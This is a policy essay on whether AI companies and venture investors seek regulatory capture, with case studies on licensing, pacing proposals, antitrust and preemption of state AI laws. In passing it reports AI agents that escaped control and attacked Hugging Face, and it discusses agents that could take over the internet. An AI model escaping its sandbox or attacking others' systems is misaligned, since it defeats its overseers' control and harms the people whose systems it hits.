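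The directive might instead have been meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence against a purely personal motive, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but it had also agreed to the government's request.

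The cut in the review from 90 days to 30 and the drafting of the accord are better evidence of industry influence, but neither yet meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Ninety days might have been longer than the government needed, in which case the industry's objection improved the order. The accord would meet the standard more easily if it led Congress not to pass a law the public needed, but the newly elected Congress had not yet taken office by early December.

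Leverage and capture can also reinforce each other. Just Security describes a government that controls a chokepoint and uses it to reward allies and punish enemies. Companies that stay on good terms with such a government gain protection and a say in the rules. Once a company has given in to pressure and borne the burden of government testing, it also benefits if its competitors must do the same. Anthropic's June 30 announcement asked for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It may have wanted such rules anyway, but after June it had an additional commercial reason to want them.

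Startups can lose in either case, because they have no seat in meetings where industry influences officials and no large product or military contract to bargain with when officials pressure industry. Critics can make this part of their argument without proving that anyone intended to exclude startups. It is an argument against informal executive power, and it tends to support published rules, which many of the same critics have opposed.

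The Atlantic Council article proposes several such rules. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model. Before shutting down a widely used one, it would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Companies could appeal, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The expiry date would not have helped Anthropic, because the controls lasted only 18 days, but with a written finding Congress could have checked whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale.

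## Case study: AI companies that ask to be regulated

The charge of entry-barrier capture rests mainly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have asked lawmakers to do. Critics pressed it hardest after Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, an essay by an Anthropic co-founder in October 2025, and calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Each time, the companies proposed rules that would bind themselves, so the charge depends on who else the rules would bind and what the companies would get in return.

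### Altman's licensing proposal, May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a license from a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman wanted those standards to cover dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent audits.

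He also said that new laws should not slow small companies, open-source projects or researchers working on a smaller scale. A week later he and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that models below "a significant capability threshold" should need no licenses or audits. They did not say where the threshold should be. If Congress had set it just below GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, few developers would have needed a license at first, but anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI would soon have needed one.

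The first warnings about capture came at the hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, said that badly designed rules could keep out small companies by imposing burdens only large ones could bear. Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let injured people sue. Critics could also point to a motive, since a licensing requirement could have protected Google and OpenAI from open-source competition. Less than two weeks earlier, a Google researcher had warned in a leaked memo that neither company had a "moat" against open-source developers.

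But OpenAI later stopped asking for licensing. That June, Time reported that the company had lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and he asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 he wanted mandatory evaluations but still no approval process, according to LeoDex's *Sam Altman pitches post-development AI regulation to Capitol Hill*.

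A company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors, or that thought only licensing could prevent a disaster, would probably have kept asking for it as more rivals appeared. Altman said in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony. OpenAI's change of position is easier to explain if the company was adapting to politics, or if it supported strict rules most readily when they were far off.

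### Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

In "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear," published on October 13, 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared people in AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thought people who looked closely at AI would find a real creature they did not understand. His policy proposal was much milder than the metaphor. He urged the public to force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, and did not ask for licensing.

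The next day Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The Decoder reported that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's SB 53 publicly before it passed. Clark replied that Anthropic had done so only because Congress had failed to act, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone. He added that disclosure rules might prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one he thought had hurt nuclear power.

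Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He pointed out that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted smaller companies from the law's main requirements. He also said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This second argument is incomplete, because a company that sells to startups can still want to limit how many of them compete with it.

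Sacks was wrong about SB 53 if he meant that it heavily burdened startups, since hardly any were large enough for it to cover. He also overstated Anthropic's role in the "frenzy". State lawmakers introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, many on subjects such as deepfakes. But he had reason to suspect that Anthropic would push for more than disclosure.

### From disclosure to mandatory testing

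Eight months later, Anthropic asked for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to safeguards against political favoritism.

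Amodei explained the change with an argument that venture investors also make. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure, partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future". Amodei thought the hacking ability of the company's Mythos model had now removed the uncertainty. Sacks was right that disclosure was a first step, although Amodei said so openly and gave a reason that others could check.

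Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Two days after the report, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models. A company that asks the government for the power to block models risks officials using that power against its own.

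The argument resumed in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted companies by revenue, training cost or capability. Sacks then compared a new agency to the state offices that license drivers, calling it a "DMV for AI" where models would wait in long queues for approval. Kahn pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which must follow safety rules. A restaurant inspection costs little compared with opening a restaurant, so the comparison fits audits better than it fits long waits for approval.

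### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

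The signers wanted to make a slowdown possible later, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They said that companies faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

The letter is evidence that concern about AI is widespread among the people building it, since more than a thousand employees of rival companies are unlikely to have all been pretending. It is weaker evidence about the companies' motives, because many employees own shares that would gain value from a barrier to entry, and because sincere people can support a rule that others want for profit, as in Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists.

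### The proposals of September 2026

OpenAI called for binding federal rules on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and he opposed using them to restrict open-weight models. He also proposed that companies promptly notify any organization whose systems their models break into, which would have meant that Hugging Face did not have to search for its attacker.

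Lehane also endorsed four California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature. He endorsed no particular bill in Congress, saying only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He was worried that AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, faster than people could learn to control the results. He also thought that a group of agents as uncooperative as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

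1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access to its work, much as an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

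Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred limits based on "checkpoints". For example, a model able to escape common sandboxes would need certified safety properties before release. He thought limits on computing power would be easier to evade. He wrote that for companies to cooperate, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

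Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Sacks replied "go ahead" on September 13. In his post, reprinted by Townhall (2026), he said Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly in frontier AI and could slow down by themselves. He told them to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would supersede product liability.

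Two days later, FTC chairman Ferguson said that a company asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". He said he was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. In his view, the regulations would keep out new competitors, and the exemption made the request even more suspicious. The combination does deserve suspicion, because rules that keep out newcomers benefit established companies more if those companies can also agree not to compete with one another.

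### Why companies may not slow down alone

Suppose two leading developers each choose whether to slow down, with these profits in billions of dollars:

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 40 | 10 |
| Company keeps racing | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by racing whatever its rival does: $60 billion rather than $40 billion if the rival slows down, and $30 billion rather than $10 billion if the rival races. Both therefore race and earn $30 billion each, although each would earn $40 billion if they slowed down together. A company could sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down first. A law that imposed an expected penalty of more than $20 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice in either case.

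The penalty needed depends on the chance of catching a violation; at 50%, it would have to exceed $40 billion. This is why Amodei wanted evaluators inside the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without that backing could reveal that a company was racing but would give it little reason to stop.

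Sacks could reply that lawsuits already reduce the reward for racing. If the risk of liability cut the expected profit of a company that raced alone from $60 billion to $35 billion, each company would slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Reliable evaluators might then be enough, without a new penalty. Whether this is realistic depends on how much a developer would have to pay after an accident, which is uncertain because of gaps in existing law.

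Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but antitrust law may forbid that kind of private agreement.

Experience since July supports part of his argument. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. It announced a second pause in late September after agents escaped again, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently slow down for weeks without permission. One company would find it much harder to bear alone the year or two of delay that Amodei hoped to gain, especially since the lead in business sales had changed hands within the previous three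 years.

### The waiver and the consumers' lawsuit

Antitrust law treats sharing safety information very differently from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Several experts told reporters that existing law allows companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks, and that antitrust officials had earlier approved sharing information about cybersecurity. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety.

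An agreement to slow down is riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts may regard it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If a court finds that this is its only purpose, the agreement is automatically illegal. Otherwise, the court weighs its benefits to competition against the harm. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

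Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" therefore describes the part of his plan that least needs an exemption. An agreement on limits to progress is the part that probably needs one, and it would also affect competition the most. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The request may instead have been loosely worded, but Congress would still have reason to define any exemption tightly and to have a government official attend the discussions.

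On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the employees' letter in July. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and do not object to companies asking for government regulation. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when companies lobby for laws that would hurt their rivals.

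The plaintiffs will need to show an agreement, and public statements of support are not obviously one, because nobody promised a particular speed. Altman's comment that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work may help the plaintiffs. The lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay, which gives some support to his view that companies needed legal protection before they coordinated.

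### Objections from smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepted that the risks were real and that AI needed guardrails, but he objected to letting a few large companies write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compared the proposed evaluators to credit-rating agencies. In 1975 American regulators gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. His example is a stronger case for open criteria than against evaluation.

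Gomez also had a commercial interest. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own computers, beyond the control of an American supplier. After Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, Cohere received a "huge number of inbounds", its chief AI officer said in Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Because Cohere may gain customers from distrust of the leading American companies, there is reason to check Gomez's claims, as there is with Amodei's.

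Other developers feared that a freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that whoever had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market.

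Amodei did not propose a freeze, and the effect of a slowdown depends on who it covers. If only the leaders slowed to half speed, the institute would gain half a month on them every month and catch up in a year. If everyone slowed down equally, the gap would last longer. A certification requirement that applied only at the frontier would not affect followers until they reached it, but they would then have to pay for certification, probably with less money than the leaders had.

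Certification could be expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course to earn as of August. The same amount would be 40% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year. A smaller company with fewer models would presumably need less evaluation, but a law that required every frontier developer to make the same arrangement could become a serious barrier.

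The magazine also questions METR's independence. According to the magazine, METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason for the government, not the companies, to choose evaluators, though they do not show that METR would treat Anthropic leniently or its competitors harshly.

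### Rival explanations

Four motives could explain the companies' requests, and each makes different predictions:

| Explanation | Exemptions for small firms | Costs the companies accept | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Yes, unless small firms build dangerous models | Substantial, even without a law | Positions follow evidence of danger |
| Entry barriers | Few, or ones that challengers soon outgrow | Costs that would burden rivals more | Steady, and stronger as rivals catch up |
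| Shifting liability | Unimportant | Testing, in return for protection from lawsuits | Strongest after accidents |
| Publicity before stock listings | Generous, since they cost nothing | Cheap or vague promises | Strongest before a listing, then fading |

#### Exemptions

OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly proposed exempting small developers, which counts against the simplest version of the entry-barrier theory. It counts less against the version in which the rules are meant to hold back companies just behind the leaders, because an exemption based on capability ends when a challenger builds a model good enough to compete at the frontier. Someone sincerely worried about dangerous models would also end the exemption at that point, so the cutoff fits both explanations.

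#### Costs

Anthropic has accepted costs that an insincere company would probably avoid. Its annualized revenue grew by about $6 billion a month, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. If all of that growth depended on new models, delaying them by six weeks would cost about $9 billion in revenue over a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because existing models also attract new customers and Anthropic might have needed some of the time anyway. But even a tenth of $9 billion is far more than an ordinary audit costs.

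Anthropic's sacrifice has limits. Karpf notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's stock listing. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such pacing is a reasonable way to solve the coordination problem, but a company hoping to protect its lead would also want it.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company's self-imposed limit becomes an advantage only if the government extends it to rivals. Anthropic's request that governments require evaluators at other companies fits this argument. The request would be stronger evidence of an entry barrier if it had included startups, but Amodei asked for the requirement only at other frontier companies, most of which could easily afford it.

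#### Consistency

Anthropic's position has been fairly steady. Amodei recommended testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023, and in 2025 he campaigned against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). He asked for less in 2024 and 2025 than he did before or after, but has given a coherent reason.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. It proposed licensing, then resisted strict rules, then "changed tack" after its agents went rogue, as Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) put it. Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but in 2025 the company did not say it could "live with" the bill until after it passed. In August 2026, however, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to the law (Fortune, 2026). A company would behave this way whether it had learned from an accident or faced lawsuits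 over one.

#### Liability

Sacks's suspicion about liability has a precedent. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many state lawsuits over their safety. A federal approval process for AI could have the same effect if Congress wrote the law that way.

Amodei has rejected this outcome for Anthropic. In late November, he proposed legislation that included speed limits on recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that complying with such a law should not by itself protect a company from liability and that states should generally remain free to pass stricter rules, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If he means this, protection from lawsuits is very unlikely to be his main motive. But he wanted companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable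 care, a standard much easier on developers than the strict liability that some legal scholars propose. OpenAI's September statement did not address the question.

#### Publicity

The timing fits a publicity motive fairly well. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested a global slowdown in June, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also preparing a listing when it called for mandatory rules. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, and disclosing risks can help a company defend itself if shareholders later sue.

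But Amodei was asking for regulation three years before Anthropic's stock market listing, and a promise to slow down is an odd way to attract investors who want growth. Anthropic had listed by December 1 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to the company. If publicity was the main reason for the company's warnings, they should now become rarer or milder. It is too early to tell, though Amodei's November proposals were more demanding than his earlier ones.

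Sincere concern explains Anthropic's conduct better than any other single motive, though the company would also profit from some of its proposals. OpenAI's changes of position suggest that politics, accidents and legal risk have influenced it more.

### Whether the evidence proves capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a change in policy, and the companies have mostly not obtained one at the federal level. Congress never created the agency Altman proposed. By early December 2026, it had not enacted the national rules OpenAI wanted or the testing and pacing requirements Anthropic wanted, and the administration had not announced an antitrust waiver. The White House Accord resembles some of the requests but is voluntary. At most, critics can accuse the companies of attempting entry-barrier capture at the federal level.

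SB 53 is a better test because it became law with Anthropic's support. Its exemptions make it a poor barrier to startups. A critic could more plausibly argue that it is too weak, since it mostly requires large developers to write safety plans and follow them. The blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the law and keeps another that it takes more seriously. It would be corrosive capture if the public needed stricter rules and Anthropic supported SB 53 to prevent them, but Anthropic's later campaign for mandatory testing makes that motive unlikely.

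The lack of a federal law does not clear the companies either, because a company can gain a reputation for responsibility by asking for regulation while quietly helping to stop each bill that would impose it. OpenAI could reduce this suspicion by endorsing a specific federal bill before it passes, and both companies could publish the amendments they request.

There is also no public evidence of intent, such as internal documents showing that executives at either company supported a rule because it would exclude competitors. The consumers' lawsuit could uncover such documents if a judge lets it proceed.

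## Case study: investors in government and the campaign against state AI laws

Venture investors accuse AI developers of using government for private gain, but they have themselves held posts in the Trump administration and campaigned to override state AI laws. If that campaign weakened rules the public needed, it would be corrosive capture.

### Sacks's posts and ethics waivers

Sacks worked in the White House as a special government employee, a status that lets outside experts advise the government temporarily while keeping their private jobs. He took no government salary and stayed at Craft Ventures.

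The status allows up to 130 days of work in a 365-day period. Someone who started on inauguration day 2025 and worked every weekday would have used up the allowance by late July. To stay within the limit for a full year, Sacks could average only two and a half days a week. In a September 2025 letter posted by Senator Warren's office, lawmakers questioned whether he had passed the limit. His term ended in late March 2026, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). That month Trump made him co-chair of the president's science council, alongside Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

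Federal criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban if it finds an official's stake too small to influence their work. On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel waived any conflict Sacks might have over policies for the crypto industry as a whole, according to a memo quoted by The Lever. A second waiver covered AI.

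Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called both documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked the rigorous analysis such waivers need. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website objected that the public could not check the crypto waiver's claims, because the White House had not released Sacks's financial disclosure.

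### What Sacks sold and what he kept

*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. Axios (2025) reported that he also appeared to be selling his stakes in xAI, Meta and other large AI companies. The White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might pose a conflict of interest.

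The New York Times' review of Sacks's filings, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), found that he still had 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver listed only 11 of those 449 as AI interests and classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products and 41 had AI in their names. According to the waiver, many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business but were likely to later.

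Many small stakes can add up to a large interest when one policy affects them all. If the 449 stakes were worth $500,000 each, a policy that made AI startups 10% more valuable would earn their owners about $22 million, though no single stake would look important. The filings omit the value of the remaining stakes, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure.

The Times also named companies that stood to gain from particular policies. The AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped draft, promoted autonomous drones for the military, and he had a stake in the drone maker Anduril. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which works with issuers of stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and Sacks supported a 2025 law likely to expand the stablecoin business. His spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo and that military use of AI was an obvious inclusion in the plan.

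Sacks denies any conflict of interest. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. His lawyers argued that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics found necessary, according to The Block's *David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025). They also said Congress designed his status to bring private-sector experts into government, and that the Times had played down similar conflicts among Democratic advisers, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. The Times stood by its article.

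This is a good answer to the charge that Sacks broke ethics rules, and no agency is known to have found that he did. It is a weaker answer to the charge that he had a financial interest in AI policy, because a person can lose money by entering government and still hold stakes in hundreds of companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. But Sacks sold his stakes in several of the largest companies and kept startups, so his attacks on Anthropic probably weren't meant to help a rival frontier developer in his portfolio.

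### Andreessen Horowitz's people and holdings

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Marc Andreessen among the first 13 members of the science council. The other members include Zuckerberg, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Taylor (2026) notes in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all the members are current or former heads of large technology companies. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that Biden's AI safety board had no one from startups. Trump's council includes the head of a fusion startup, but nobody on it is known for running an AI startup.

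Former partners of the firm have held more powerful jobs. Sriram Krishnan, one of them, advised the White House on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him and Sacks as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. When Krishnan prepared to leave in June 2026, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their push to override state laws.

Scott Kupor, formerly the firm's managing partner, runs the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, a complaint filed by the watchdog group CREW in August 2026, alleges that he had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a partner in a government technology program. The complaint is not a finding of wrongdoing.

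Andreessen Horowitz calls its program an agenda for little tech, but its investments range from new startups to some of the largest AI developers. It has invested in xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, and led a $2 billion funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. It would therefore gain both from rules that burden OpenAI less and from rules that help startups compete with OpenAI.

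The firm also invested in Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued after her son's death. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for an advocacy group called the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) surveys 18 of the firm's most criticized investments, including companion apps and gambling platforms. Johnston chose the worst cases, so the survey is weak evidence about the firm's typical investment. But state lawmakers often write AI laws about these products, which gives the firm a reason to oppose such laws that is unrelated to keeping markets open to newcomers.

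### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Senate Republicans then tied the ban to federal money for broadband, partly to satisfy the rule that such bills must concern the budget.

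Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. There was less opposition to the moratorium than that count suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and then withdrew her support. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, Cruz voted to remove it too. Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn, but Republican leaders left it out.

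### The December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework

Sacks's side then turned to the president. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14365*, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also required the task force to consult Sacks's office. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband program. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months.

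A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat that states will lose funding. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement is the closest the campaign has come to removing a major state law, but the lawsuits may not have caused it. Colorado's governor had been asking for changes since the day he signed the original law, and local businesses had lobbied against it.

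On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a nonbinding four-page framework prepared by Kratsios and Sacks. The White House asked Congress to replace "fifty discordant" standards with a single "minimally burdensome" one, as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. It also proposed protections for children. The framework would leave oversight to existing agencies and block state laws on AI development, according to DHInsights and the law firm Alston & Bird. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework also warns against "open-ended liability".

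### Where preemption stood in December 2026

In July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By early December, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules.

The most developed bill in Congress has moved away from what the investors wanted. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from putting new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

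On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed turning even that limited ban into a floor, which would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in force. Companies would therefore not get the single national rulebook they had asked for. If the federal law required an annual audit and California required one every six months, a developer would still have to follow California's schedule.

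### The case for one national rule

Andreessen wrote on X in November 2025 that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The investors' economic argument depends on fixed costs. If 20 states each required a different AI assessment that cost $50,000 a year, a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on assessments, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.01%. A single national assessment would cut the startup's spending to 0.25% of revenue.

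At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance becomes too hard.

How much preemption would save depends on how different the state laws are. If one assessment satisfied all 20 states, the startup would already pay close to what it would pay under a single national law. New York rewrote its frontier law to resemble California's, and both spare small companies from most duties. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which only 131, or 12%, became law. The group also estimates that preemption would be worth $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Of that,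 $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. Preemption has support from large companies as well as startups, since CCIA's members include Google, Amazon and Meta.

The investors' constitutional argument is sounder. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict California law can change what Texans can use, even though they have no vote in California. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument about interstate commerce. Congress clearly has the power to set national rules for such a market, but it is less clear that courts will strike down state laws when Congress has not acted. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

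### What preemption would remove

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal safety standard. Developers would have had no specific legal duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident, since no federal law requires either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected even to the three-year ban, saying at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

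Preemption can also conflict with the critics' argument that existing law is enough. Most negligence and product-liability law and much consumer-protection law is state law. If Congress blocked state lawsuits as well as state regulations, it would remove much of the law that Sacks says keeps developers careful. Yet the framework he helped prepare warned Congress against open-ended liability.

Careful drafting could resolve this conflict. The House moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, which would probably have preserved ordinary negligence suits. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable law more explicitly. But companies could still argue in court that a particular lawsuit is really a new rule on AI development. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in June that the industry would use the three-year ban in this way, according to Broadband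 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Election spending in 2026

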